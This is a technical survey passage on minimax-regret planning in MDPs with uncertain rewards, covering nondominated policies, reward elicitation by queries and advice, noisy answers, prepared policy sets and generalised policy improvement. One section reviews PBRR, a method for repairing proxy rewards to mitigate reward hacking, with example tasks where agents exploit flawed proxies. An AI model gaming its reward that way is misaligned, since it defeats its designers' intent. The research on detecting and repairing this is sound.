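The number of states matters much less. With two attributes in the reward, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies only from about 3 to 11. A large problem with a simple reward can therefore be easier than a small one where every state-action pair has its own unknown reward.

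### Working with an incomplete list

A planner can also stop πWitness early and use the policies found so far. An incomplete list makes the computed regret too low, because it leaves out some policies the adversary could choose. In the left/right example, a planner whose list contained only left would go left and compute a maximum regret of 0, when the true figure is 4.5.

The *value error* ε of a list of policies is the largest difference, over all feasible rewards, between the return of the best policy overall and that of the best policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret computed from the list is at most ε too low, and that the resulting policy's true maximum regret is within 2ε of the smallest achievable.

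The 2ε can be reduced to ε because, for any policy, the incomplete list lowers the computed maximum regret by at most ε. The chosen policy's computed maximum regret is no higher than the true minimax regret, so its true maximum regret is at most the minimax regret plus ε.

The order in which πWitness processes policies affects how fast ε falls. Regan and Boutilier give priority to policies that improved the list most when they were added. On random MDPs with 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 0.02 after 500 policies. Generating those policies took under 2 hours on average, but the planner has to do this only once. Each minimax computation then took less than 0.4 seconds.

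Regan and Boutilier could measure these errors because they had also computed the exact answer. A planner who needs to stop early doesn't have that answer, and πWitness doesn't output ε as it runs. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) gives an algorithm that does. It divides the feasible rewards into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within a region, the best achievable return is convex in the reward and the listed policy's return is linear, so the difference between them is largest at one of the region's corners. The largest difference at any corner is therefore exactly ε. The algorithm computes the optimal policy at each corner, adds the one from the corner where the difference is largest, and redraws the regions.

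In tests, ε fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small MDPs, but its advantage narrowed as the reward dimension grew.

The 2011 paper also shows how to update the list while a user answers questions about the reward. Each answer shrinks the feasible set, so some policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. In the left/right example, if an answer establishes that r_R is at least 0.6, the planner can drop left. The planner tests each policy with a small linear program. It can often skip this test by storing the reward for which the policy was first found to be optimal, since the policy stays if that reward is still feasible. Removing policies makes room for new ones, so the approximation can improve without slowing down the calculation between questions.

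### Moving from one region to the next

πWitness slows down as its list grows, because each test compares a change with every policy found so far. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid these comparisons. A policy is optimal for a reward exactly when no one-step change improves it. For a fixed policy, this condition is a set of linear inequalities on the reward, with at most one for each state-action pair. The inequalities describe the region of rewards for which the policy is optimal, and computing them doesn't require any other policy.

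Neighbouring regions belong to different policies. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each of its boundaries, computes the optimal policy on the other side, and repeats this from each new region until it has visited them all. The work per policy doesn't depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, so the total time is linear in the number of nondominated policies. Oh and Kim report that the method is orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

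Their approximate version follows random straight lines through the feasible set and collects the optimal policies along them, without solving any linear programs. They compared it with an early-stopped πWitness on problems with 64 states, 5 actions and a reward dimension of 4:

| Target error in minimax regret | Straight-line method | πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 19 seconds, 575 policies | 147 seconds, 56 policies |
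| Below 5% | 26 seconds, 730 policies | 243 seconds, 72 policies |
| Below 1% | 33 seconds, 842 policies | No result |

The straight-line method is faster but needs about ten times as many policies for the same accuracy, because it cannot prioritise the useful ones. A longer list slows every later regret calculation. If a planner can prepare the list overnight but must then respond to a user quickly, the shorter list may be worth the extra preparation time.

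These problems had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average, compared with 10 in Regan and Boutilier's problems with the same numbers of states and reward dimensions. The dimension alone is a poor predictor of this number. The gap may be partly because Regan and Boutilier's four unknown values came in pairs, one for each yes/no attribute. Adding the same amount to both values in a pair doesn't change how policies compare, so only the difference within each of the two pairs mattered.

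### Why a step-by-step calculation overstates regret

Ordinary planning uses *dynamic programming*, which solves one time step at a time, working backwards. It is far faster than the methods above, but Regan and Boutilier reject it for minimax regret because it would let the adversary set the rewards independently at each step.

Suppose that on each of two days a decision-maker chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an option with an unknown reward between 0 and 1, which is the same on both days. Ignoring discounting, a policy that takes each option once has a maximum regret of 0.5. If the unknown reward is 1, the policy loses 0.5 on the day it takes the sure reward. If it is 0, the policy loses 0.5 on the other day. Calculating the maximum regret separately for each day and adding the results gives 1, because the unknown reward is set to 1 on the day the policy takes the sure reward and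 to 0 on the other day. This calculation misses the benefit of taking each option once, which depends on the unknown reward being the same on both days.

Maximin doesn't have this problem here, because the worst value for the policy's return is 0 on both days. Dynamic programming handles maximin well when the uncertainty is *rectangular*, meaning that the possibilities at one state-action pair don't depend on what is true at another, so the feasible set contains every combination of them. Uncertainty is rectangular when each reward has its own interval, but not when a constraint links two rewards, such as "L is at least as good as R".

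In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes develop a form of dynamic programming for regret that also allows uncertain transitions. They work with costs and with tasks that end at a goal. In terms of discounted rewards, their *regret Bellman equation* is

reg(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) reg(s′) ].

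Here V\*(s) is the best return from s, Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and the inner sum runs over next states s′. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the loss from taking action a if every later choice is optimal. The equation adds up these losses along the policy's path. It holds for any known MDP because the optimal value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the best return from the start and the policy's own return.

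To find a policy for an uncertain MDP, the algorithm applies this equation with an adversary who picks the worst candidate MDP after each action. Rigter and colleagues claim that the result is exact when the uncertainty is independent, but this appears to be too strong. The left/right example has only one unknown reward, so its uncertainty is trivially independent. If the policy goes left, the adversary sets r_R to 1, and if it goes right, the adversary sets r_R to 0. The loss is 4.5 either way, so the algorithm gives 4.5 for every policy, including the coin toss, whose true maximum regret is 2.25.

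The same error can occur without randomisation. Suppose a decision-maker can accept an offer X, worth between 0 and 1, or decline it and then choose between Y, also worth between 0 and 1, and a sure 0.5. Declining X and taking the sure 0.5 has a maximum regret of 0.5. The step-by-step calculation instead gives 1, because it adds a loss of 0.5 from declining X (if X is 1 and Y is at most 0.5) to a loss of 0.5 from passing up Y (if Y is 1), even though no single value of Y produces both losses. Accepting X has a true maximum regret of 1, so the calculation gives both policies the same value when one has half the maximum regret of the other.

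The step-by-step figure is still a valid upper bound on maximum regret, because the adversary could use the same candidate reward at every step. A planner can use it as a guarantee, but it may be much too high and lead to a poor choice of policy.

Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary is too powerful under dependent uncertainty, so they make it keep the same candidate for n steps at a time. In the two-day example, n = 2 gives the correct figure of 0.5. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the bound the algorithm achieves. However, the planner must solve a mixed-integer program for each block of n steps, and the number of states reachable within a block can grow exponentially with n.

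The experiments covered medical treatment, disaster rescue and the navigation of an underwater glider through real ocean-current forecasts. For the glider, the candidates were 12 hourly forecasts, because the time of the mission was unknown. Increasing n substantially lowered the maximum regret. The only strong competitor was a mixed-integer program that finds the best deterministic policy that doesn't depend on time. It scaled badly and found no solution to the medical problem within the 600-second limit. With larger n, the new method did better even where the program finished, partly because its policies can depend on the time within each block.

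### Sampling candidate models

When transitions are uncertain, the planner can draw a finite sample of candidate MDPs and choose the policy that minimises the largest regret over the sample. Each candidate is a complete model, so the sample preserves any links between parameters. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to tasks with a fixed number of steps.

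Their optimisation problem contains products of a policy's action probabilities and the values of those actions. Both are unknown, so the problem is not linear. They rewrite each product as a difference of two squares,

πv = ((v + π)/2)² − ((v − π)/2)²,

and approximate each square by a series of straight segments. The result is a mixed-integer program. The error in regret is at most |A|h(1 − γ^(H−1))/(4(1−γ)), where |A| is the number of actions, H is the number of steps and h is the spacing between the squares of neighbouring break points. Halving h halves the error bound but makes the program larger. For policies that never randomise, the rewriting is exact.

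The program also grows with the number of candidates, so the planner needs a small but varied sample. An earlier paper by Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, picks candidates greedily so that their optimal policies differ as much as possible. On a 4 × 4 grid with uncertain obstacles and rewards, 15 candidates chosen this way were enough to bring the regret on the sample within 10% of the regret on a test set of 250. But the test set is also finite, and a policy's largest regret over any sample is only a lower bound on its largest regret over the full set. Agreement between two samples is therefore evidence that the policy is good but does not guarantee it.

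Even with 15 candidates, the mixed-integer program was slow. Ahmed and colleagues therefore propose two substitutes for regret that are easier to minimise.

*Cumulative expected myopic regret* compares each action's immediate reward with the best immediate reward available in the same state, and adds up the differences. Ahmed and colleagues say they couldn't exploit independent uncertainty for regret itself, but they can use dynamic programming for this substitute. However, myopic regret ignores an action's effect on later rewards. In the left/right example, both actions have an immediate reward of 0 and neither L nor R offers a choice, so every policy has a myopic regret of 0. Myopic regret can also exceed true regret, since an optimal policy that gives up some reward now for more later has positive myopic regret and no true regret. The earlier paper stated that myopic regret never exceeds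 true regret, but the 2017 paper drops this claim and bounds the difference in both directions.

*One-step regret* uses an algorithm that finds a local optimum, a policy that the planner can't improve by changing the action probabilities at any single time step. With all other steps fixed, the policy's return under each candidate reward is linear in the probabilities at that step, so a linear program gives the best change. The algorithm works backwards through the time steps, making this change at each one, and repeats until the improvement is negligible.

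Ahmed and colleagues compared the methods on disaster-rescue grids. They computed each policy from 15 candidates and measured its largest regret over 250:

| Method | Regret, 9 states | Time, 9 states | Regret, 100 states | Time, 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step regret | 1.75 | 2 seconds | 1.41 | 5 minutes |
| Regret, randomised policies | 1.85 | 46 seconds | 1.43 | 1 hour (limit) |
| Regret, deterministic policies | 2.27 | 0.1 seconds | 1.53 | 1 hour (limit) |
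| Myopic regret | 2.35 | 2 seconds | 1.44 | 1 hour (limit) |

The one-step regret method gave the lowest regret at every size Ahmed and colleagues tried, but this doesn't mean that a local optimum is better than a global one. On the larger grids, the other programs ran out of time, so the team used the best policy found so far. On the small grids, the program for randomised policies was only approximate, and low regret on 15 candidates doesn't ensure low regret on 250. The team also ran the one-step method from ten random starting policies and kept the best result. With 100 states, the first two methods differ by only about 1% in regret, so the main advantage is speed.

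Results for myopic regret vary between problems. On an inventory problem with independent demand, where dynamic programming applies, minimising myopic regret took 24 seconds at the largest size and gave a regret of 1.87. The program for randomised policies reached the one-hour limit with a regret of 2.01, and minimising one-step regret gave 1.76 in about two minutes. But Rigter and colleagues found that myopic regret often did poorly on their three problems, even after they extended it to blocks of n steps. A planner can reasonably use it when immediate rewards are a good guide to long-term value. Either way, the planner should evaluate the chosen policy's true regret under each candidate, which requires only ordinary planning and takes much less computation than searching for the policy.

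## Reducing regret by asking about the reward

In the left/right example, no policy has a maximum regret below 2.25 when r_R could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the planner asks the user one question, whether r_R is at least 0.5. Going right is optimal for every remaining value of r_R if the user says yes, and going left is optimal if the user says no. Either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero, although half of the original range of r_R is still possible.

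The planner can ignore the rest of the range because r_R matters only for the choice between left and right. It can therefore find a provably optimal policy without a complete reward function, but it has to choose its question well. For example, if it asks whether r_R is at least 0.9 and the user says no, the interval shrinks only to between 0 and 0.9, and the minimax regret is still 2.

### Choosing the next question

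A *bound query* is a question of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?" Each answer adds one linear constraint to the feasible reward set. Regan and Boutilier use these queries in a loop. The planner computes the minimax-regret policy for the current set and stops if that policy's maximum regret is low enough. Otherwise it issues a query, adds the constraint and recomputes the policy. The planner can stop at any point with a valid regret bound, as long as every answer was correct.

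To choose a question, the planner first computes the *gap* for each state-action pair, which is the range of values still possible there:

Δ(s, a) = max over r in C of r(s, a) − min over r in C of r(s, a).

The simpler of Regan and Boutilier's two rules is to *halve the largest gap*: the planner asks about the pair with the largest Δ and sets b at the midpoint. The *current-solution* rule also uses the midpoint, but it picks the pair with the largest value of

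max{ f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a) },

where f is the occupancy of the current minimax-regret policy and g is the occupancy of the rival policy that the adversary chose. Each product is the amount by which uncertainty about that one reward could change the policy's return.

Suppose that in the left/right example the start state also has an unknown reward, between 0 and 2, which every policy collects once. Under the largest-gap rule, the planner asks about the start state first, and the answer leaves the minimax regret at 2.25. Under the current-solution rule, the start state scores 1 × 2 = 2, while state R scores at least 4.5, because the coin-toss policy spends 4.5 units of discounted time there and the gap is 1. The planner therefore asks about R and needs no further questions.

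Both rules are heuristics, and asking about the midpoint can be a poor choice. If each step in L gives a reward of 0.1 and the true r_R is 0.05, the planner asks about 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 before it can conclude that left is best. A single question about 0.1 would have been enough.

### How many questions the planner needs

In 2009 Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. A simulated user answered every question from a known true reward. With the current-solution rule, maximum regret reached zero in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward, while the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. The largest-gap rule left only 15.6%, but most of the extra information about the reward made no difference to the policy.

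The policy's regret under the true reward was close to zero after fewer than 50 questions, well before the planner could prove that the policy was good. Regan and Boutilier could measure this regret because they knew the true reward, whereas a real planner can compute only the maximum regret over the rewards that are still possible. A planner who stops at 50 questions may well have a near-optimal policy, but can guarantee only that its regret is no more than the current maximum.

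On the server problem, which has 900 state-action pairs, the maximum regret was near zero after 200 questions, which involved only about 12% of the pairs. Answering 200 questions is much less work than specifying 900 numbers, but at half a minute per answer it would still take a person more than an hour and a half.

### Rewards with fewer unknowns

The number of questions falls further if a few parameters determine the whole reward. A reward is *additive* if it is a sum of terms, one for each attribute of the state or action. With ten attributes that each take four values, a problem has about a million states, but an additive reward needs only 40 numbers. Each answer also constrains the reward of every state that shares the attribute value it concerns. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develop rules for choosing questions about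 such rewards, along with exact and approximate algorithms for computing robust policies. They evaluate both on computing-resource and assistive-technology problems.

Their other 2011 paper, on updating a list of nondominated policies between questions, gives figures for one assistive task. The system guides a person with dementia through an activity such as washing their hands, by giving prompts or calling a caregiver. The reward is a sum of terms for task completion, progress, delay and the intrusiveness of each prompt. Twelve unknown numbers, which a caregiver would have to supply, determine the reward at about 3,000 state-action pairs.

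To respond quickly, the planner worked with fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. An incomplete list understates maximum regret by up to its value error ε, so Regan and Boutilier add ε to the computed regret to get an upper bound, and stop asking questions only when that bound is acceptable. With a fixed list, the bound stalled after about 40 questions at roughly 18% of its starting value, and more answers couldn't lower it because the remainder came from the missing policies. When the planner used the ten seconds between questions to drop and add policies, the bound fell to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list. It reached zero after about 60 questions, or five per unknown number.

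These savings require the reward to be additive. If a caregiver minds an intrusive prompt more when the person has already been delayed, no sum of separate terms can represent this preference exactly, so the true reward lies outside the feasible set. The guarantee must then include the usual correction of 2δ/(1−γ), where δ is the largest error of the best additive approximation.

### Advice in place of numbers

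Users may find it easier to compare outcomes or name an action than to put a bound on a reward. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini assume that the planner has a ranking of the individual rewards but not their numerical values. The planner asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards while it computes the policy, rather than beforehand.

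*An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) considers users who name the best action in a state. In the left/right example, the advice "go right from the start" gives the planner the same information as a yes to "is r_R at least 0.5?". In general, though, advice about a single action doesn't translate into linear constraints on the reward, because whether an action is best depends on the best choices afterwards, which also depend on the reward. Benavent and Zanuttini therefore add the advice as a constraint in the mixed-integer program for maximum regret.

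They also let the user name the outcome that made the action worthwhile. Their example is a driver who prefers a slightly longer road because it passes a canyon. If the driver says only "take that road", a navigation system may take it and then switch back to the shorter one as soon as possible. If the driver adds that they want to see the canyon, the system can stay on the road until the canyon and then switch.

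On 50 random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, the two kinds of regret moved differently. Bound queries were efficient at lowering the maximum regret over the feasible rewards. Advice did badly on that measure but quickly lowered the regret under the user's true reward. Advice identifies good actions for one particular user, and it can leave many other rewards feasible under which those actions cost a lot elsewhere. (Benavent and Zanuttini report that maximum regret was even higher with advice than without it. Minimax regret can't rise when the feasible set shrinks, so this probably reflects how they computed or scored the policies.)

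Taking advice in stages was usually worthwhile. When the user commented on the agent's first policy all at once, the agent received 17 pieces of advice on average. When the agent instead replanned after each piece and showed the user the result, fewer than ten pieces led to a better policy, at least when the advice named only actions. The staged approach did badly, however, on a family of problems with many equally short routes through states of unknown reward. The researchers say this is because their selection rules, adapted from the two rules for bound queries, rarely led to advice about states off the current route. On those problems, a single batch of advice that named both actions and outcomes worked very well.

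### Repairing a proxy reward with comparisons

A planner with a proxy reward can also ask where the proxy is wrong. The 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It writes the true reward as the proxy plus a correction c(s, a, s′) and learns the correction from a user's comparisons between runs. The method also needs a reference policy, such as one from simple heuristics or an earlier system, which doesn't have to be good. Each round has three steps:

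1. Train a policy on the corrected proxy. In the first round the correction is zero.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy several times, and ask the user to compare runs of one with runs of the other.
3. Fit the correction again to all the comparisons so far.

The fitting step uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that the user prefers run 1 to run 2 is

1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

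where R₁ and R₂ are the discounted returns of the two runs. The basic objective is to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Many corrections fit the answers equally well, because one can explain a preference either by raising the reward of the preferred run or by lowering that of the other. PBRR adds two penalties to choose between them. If the original proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction small on both. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the second keeps it small on the preferred run, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the rejected one. The researchers chose this because harmful proxies usually give too much reward to something, and the penalties fade as evidence accumulates in case this proxy is different.

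A one-step problem with four options shows how the method can succeed or fail. The reference policy chooses B.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B (reference) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The first policy chooses A. The user prefers B, so the correction lowers A's reward below B's, and the next policy chooses C. The user prefers C to B, which agrees with the proxy, so nothing changes after that. In case 1, the planner has found the best option after one correction. In case 2, it also stays with C, but its regret is 5 because no comparison involves D.

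The researchers address this with a variant that explores more widely. It tracks the policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, the statistical counterpart of nondominated policies, and finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain. The user compares these two instead of the trained and reference policies if doing so would be much more informative, or if either the trained or the reference policy can no longer be optimal.

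The paper proves that this variant's cumulative regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, where each round's regret is the average regret of the two policies compared. The proof assumes that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, that the user's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that the planner knows limits W and B on the sizes of the weights and features.

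The constant in front of √T can be very large. It contains a factor κ, the largest value of e^z + 2 + e^−z for z between −BW and BW, which is about 22,000 when BW is 10. κ can be this large because the user nearly always prefers a run that is far better than the other, so the answers carry little information about how much better it is.

The √T bound doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which omits the extra exploration because finding all the policies that might still be optimal was intractable in those tasks. A different theorem applies to this version if the user judges each run by its regret and makes no errors, the comparisons are exhaustive, and the corrected reward agrees with every answer. Under these conditions, a trained policy that stays the same from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference policy, though the theorem doesn't limit how far that policy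 can be from optimal, as case 2 illustrates. These conditions didn't strictly hold in the experiments, because the simulated users judged total reward and made random errors.

The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks in which optimising the proxy leads to bad behaviour:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Also rewards visits to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
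| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so the controlled cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

PBRR's final policy was better than the reference policy in every task. After two rounds, its true return was well above every other method's on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, it only matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. These results are averages over three random seeds.

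Both the penalties and the use of the reference policy contributed. Without the penalties on the tomato task, the correction raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, and the trained policy copied that policy instead of looking for other tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, a method that learned the reward from scratch rewarded any visit to a tomato, and its policy stayed at a single one. PBRR didn't always fully repair the reward. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

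Two rounds of PBRR on the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons, which the researchers simulated because asking experts would have been too expensive. This number isn't directly comparable with the about 100 bound queries in Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs, because those problems had 50 unknown rewards and known transitions, while PBRR fits a neural network to tasks with far larger state spaces.

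### When an answer is wrong

With bound queries, one wrong answer can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose r_R is 0, but the user says it is at least 0.5. The planner goes right and calculates a maximum regret of zero, but the actual regret is 4.5. Without asking anything, the planner could have tossed a coin and kept the regret to 2.25.

Later answers don't reveal the mistake. The planner always asks about a value inside the remaining interval, so either answer is consistent with everything the user has said. If the planner kept asking about r_R, the user would correctly say no to 0.75, then to 0.625 and so on, and the interval would shrink toward 0.5. To detect the error, the planner has to ask about a value that earlier answers have excluded, for example by asking whether r_R is at least 0.3.

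Regan and Boutilier treat answers as exact constraints and leave noisy answers to future work. Benavent and Zanuttini define advice as correct under the user's true reward, so their results don't cover mistaken advice. The guarantee still holds when a user is unsure, because the planner can leave out the constraint.

Wrong answers add a limited amount of regret if they occur only in close cases. Suppose that users answer wrongly only when the true value is within η of the bound in the question. Every true reward value is then at most η outside its remaining interval, and the basic bound limits the regret to M + 2η/(1−γ), where M is the calculated maximum regret. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the added term is 1. The planner can guarantee lower regret by allowing for the error when it records the answer. If the user says yes when asked whether r_R is at least 0.5, the planner records that r_R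 is at least 0.45 and goes right with probability 0.91, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.41.

Random errors are harder to handle because they accumulate. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 answers are all correct is only about 37%. The planner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. With an error rate of 10%, asking each of 100 questions 11 times reduces the chance that any majority answer is wrong to about 3%, but the user must then answer 1,100 questions.

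The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors without excluding any reward. A wrong answer makes the true reward look less likely, but later answers can outweigh it. Errors also become rarer as the difference between two runs' returns grows. The user picks the worse run 38% of the time if the returns differ by 0.5, but only 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. PBRR's √T bound therefore holds despite noise, provided that the noise has this form. A user who misunderstands what a run shows, and confidently prefers the wrong one, violates the assumption.

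Repeating a question doesn't correct consistent errors either. Few people can say directly whether a reward is at least 0.5 on a scale from worst to best, so an analyst might ask whether they would prefer it to a gamble with a 50% chance of the best reward and a 50% chance of the worst. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a University of Waterloo thesis, cites strong evidence from psychology that people systematically depart from expected utility when they judge gambles. It shows that standard elicitation can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a model that describes such choices better. For example, if a user treats a 50% chance as though it were 40%, the gamble seems worth only 0.4. When r_R is 0.45, that user prefers R every time, so the planner wrongly records that r_R is at least 0.5, however often it repeats the question.

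## Preparing policies before the reward is revealed

A planner who asks a user questions learns about the reward before choosing a policy. In other problems the reward becomes known without any questions, but only after part of the planning has to be finished. A maintenance team, for example, may have to write its procedures months before it learns what spare parts will cost. The regret it can guarantee then depends on what it has to fix in advance. In the left/right example, where r_R is between 0 and 1, the smallest possible maximum regrets are:

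| What the planner fixes before learning r_R | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|
| One deterministic policy | 4.5 |
| One randomised policy | 2.25 |
| Two deterministic policies, to choose between later | 0 |

A planner who must choose a policy before the reward is revealed cannot guarantee a regret below the minimax regret. If the reward is revealed first, the order of minimising and maximising is reversed, and max over r of (min over f of R(f, r)) is zero because the planner can choose an optimal policy for each reward.

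### A small set of prepared policies

Often a planner can prepare more than one policy but not one for every possible reward. Lutz and colleagues give the example of a rescue team that will learn the layout of a disaster area just before it sets out. Each plan has to be written, approved and practised, so the team can have only a few. Their *k-policy problem* is to choose k policies in advance so as to minimise

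max over M of (min over i of the regret of πᵢ in M),

where M ranges over a finite list of candidate MDPs and i over the k policies. When only the reward is uncertain, a complete list of nondominated policies brings this to zero, so the planner never needs more policies than that list contains.

Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic, memoryless policies. A policy with memory could use what has happened so far to identify which candidate it is in and adapt, so a single policy could replace several. They exclude randomisation mainly to keep the number of policies finite.

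The problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. The proof encodes a logical formula as a list of MDPs, one for each clause. Each state stands for a variable, and the action taken there sets the variable to true or false. The decision-maker visits the variables in turn and earns a reward of 1 as soon as one of its settings satisfies the clause. A policy with zero regret in every MDP is therefore an assignment that satisfies the formula, and finding one is a standard NP-hard problem.

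The MDPs in this proof differ in their transitions. With shared transitions and a short list of rewards, a linear program finds the best randomised policy, but the best deterministic policy is still hard to find. Suppose a decision-maker passes through five states and chooses a or b in each. Under one candidate reward, only a earns reward, in amounts of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Under the other, only b does, in the same amounts. Ignoring discounting, the best return is 12 in both cases, and a policy's regret under one reward equals its return under the other. A deterministic policy can reduce its maximum regret to 6 only by splitting the amounts into equal halves, here 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2. Deciding whether a list of numbers has such a split is NP-hard in general. A randomised policy that tosses a coin between "always a" and "always b" achieves a maximum regret of 6 without any search.

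To solve the k-policy problem exactly, Lutz and colleagues use two nested searches. The outer search divides the candidate MDPs into k groups, and the inner one finds the best single policy for each group. Both use *branch and bound*, which builds up a solution one decision at a time and abandons a partial solution once it can prove that no completion will beat the best solution found so far. The proofs use two lower bounds:

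- Adding an MDP to a group can't reduce the group's minimax regret. If two MDPs already conflict badly, every grouping that puts them together is at least as bad.
- Once the inner search has fixed or excluded some actions, it finds the best remaining policy for each MDP separately. A single policy for the whole group can't do better than these, so the largest loss among them is a lower bound on its maximum regret.

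The outer search assigns the most conflicting MDPs first, which lets it discard poor groupings early. The inner search begins with the optimal policy for the average of the group's MDPs.

With k = 1 and a limit of five minutes, the algorithm found the lowest regret of any method tested on 11 of 13 problems, and was only 0.01 behind a mixed-integer program on the other two. It proved that its answer was optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program. These are the exact regrets of the best single policy on the smallest version of each benchmark:

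| Benchmark | Uncertain features | Candidate MDPs | Regret with one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | Rate of requests, energy price | 6 | 5.92 |
| Frozen Lake | Position of holes in the ice | 7 | 1.00 |
| Cliff Walking | Wind | 5 | 0.66 |
| Maintenance | Cost of repair and replacement | 18 | 555 |
| Disaster rescue | Obstacles and swamps | 12 | 0.34 |
| Taxi | Weather, reliability of passengers | 6 | 12.5 |

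On every benchmark, adding the second policy reduced regret the most. It eliminated regret on power management and Frozen Lake and reduced it substantially on the others. Further policies helped less and less.

Maintenance is the only benchmark in which just the reward is uncertain. Its maximum regret of 555 for a single policy looks large because the discount factor is 0.999, but it amounts to about 0.56 per step. A simpler method than the exact search also reached 555 in under a second, by computing the optimal policy for each candidate reward and keeping the one with the lowest maximum regret, but it didn't prove that 555 was the minimum. With k = 2, the exact algorithm solved versions with up to 501 states or 100 candidate rewards within about 100 seconds.

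Lutz and colleagues describe the restriction to deterministic policies as mild on their benchmarks, since small sets of such policies often reach zero regret. But the restriction can greatly increase the regret of a single policy. The only reward in Frozen Lake is 1 for reaching the goal, so a regret of 1.00 means that every deterministic policy almost never reaches the goal in at least one layout. In each layout, however, one of the two prepared policies is optimal, so tossing a coin to choose between them at the start, without knowing the layout, would give a maximum regret of at most 0.5.

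Adding a third policy can reduce the maximum regret more than adding a second. Suppose there are three destinations and three candidate rewards, each of which makes a different destination worth 9 and the other two worth nothing. The maximum regret is 9 with one deterministic policy, still 9 with two, and 0 with three. The planner also has to identify the candidate correctly, since a mistake does the same harm as a wrong answer to a bound query.

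### Combining prepared policies

*Generalised policy improvement* (GPI) lets a planner switch between prepared policies instead of following one throughout. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return under the revealed reward from taking action a in state s and following prepared policy i afterwards. In each state, the GPI policy takes the action with the highest Qᵢ(s, a) over all actions and prepared policies.

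Suppose one policy fetches an apple and stops, and another fetches a pear and stops. Under a new reward of 1 for each fruit, with no discounting, each policy earns 1. An agent using GPI fetches one fruit, then switches to the other policy because it now has the higher value, and earns 2 in total.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states the central theorem that, from every state, the GPI policy does at least as well as every policy it draws on. Let V̄(s) be the highest return that any prepared policy achieves from s. Taking the GPI action in s and then earning V̄ from the next state is worth at least V̄(s), because following the best prepared policy was one of the options. Repeating this argument at each later state moves the V̄ term further into the future, where discounting shrinks it toward zero, so the GPI policy's own return is at least V̄(s).

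This guarantees improvement on known policies, but a bound on regret also requires the prepared policies to be good for rewards similar to the new one. If some prepared policy is optimal for a reward that differs from the new one by at most δ at every state-action pair, the basic bound limits that policy's regret under the new reward to 2δ/(1−γ). The GPI policy does at least as well, so its regret has the same limit. The planner can apply this limit using the solved reward nearest to the new one. The proof in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) is also based on the largest difference between two rewards.

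To use GPI, the planner has to evaluate every prepared policy under the new reward. *Successor features* make this quick if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a, s′) = w·φ(s, a, s′). A policy's successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature after taking action a in state s, so the policy's return from that point is w·ψ(s, a). If there is one feature for each state-action pair, ψ is the occupancy measure for a run that begins with that state and action. As *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) points out, ordinary methods for learning a policy's value can also learn ψ, with the features in place of the reward. When a new reward arrives, the planner only has to multiply ψ by the new weights.

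*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds regret by the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights already solved. If no feature vector is longer than φ_max and every estimated return is within ε of the correct value, the regret is at most

2(φ_max × min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)/(1−γ).

The first term follows from the argument above, because the two rewards differ by at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖ at any transition. The second accounts for errors in the estimates, which may lead GPI at every step to choose an action up to 2ε worse than the best available.

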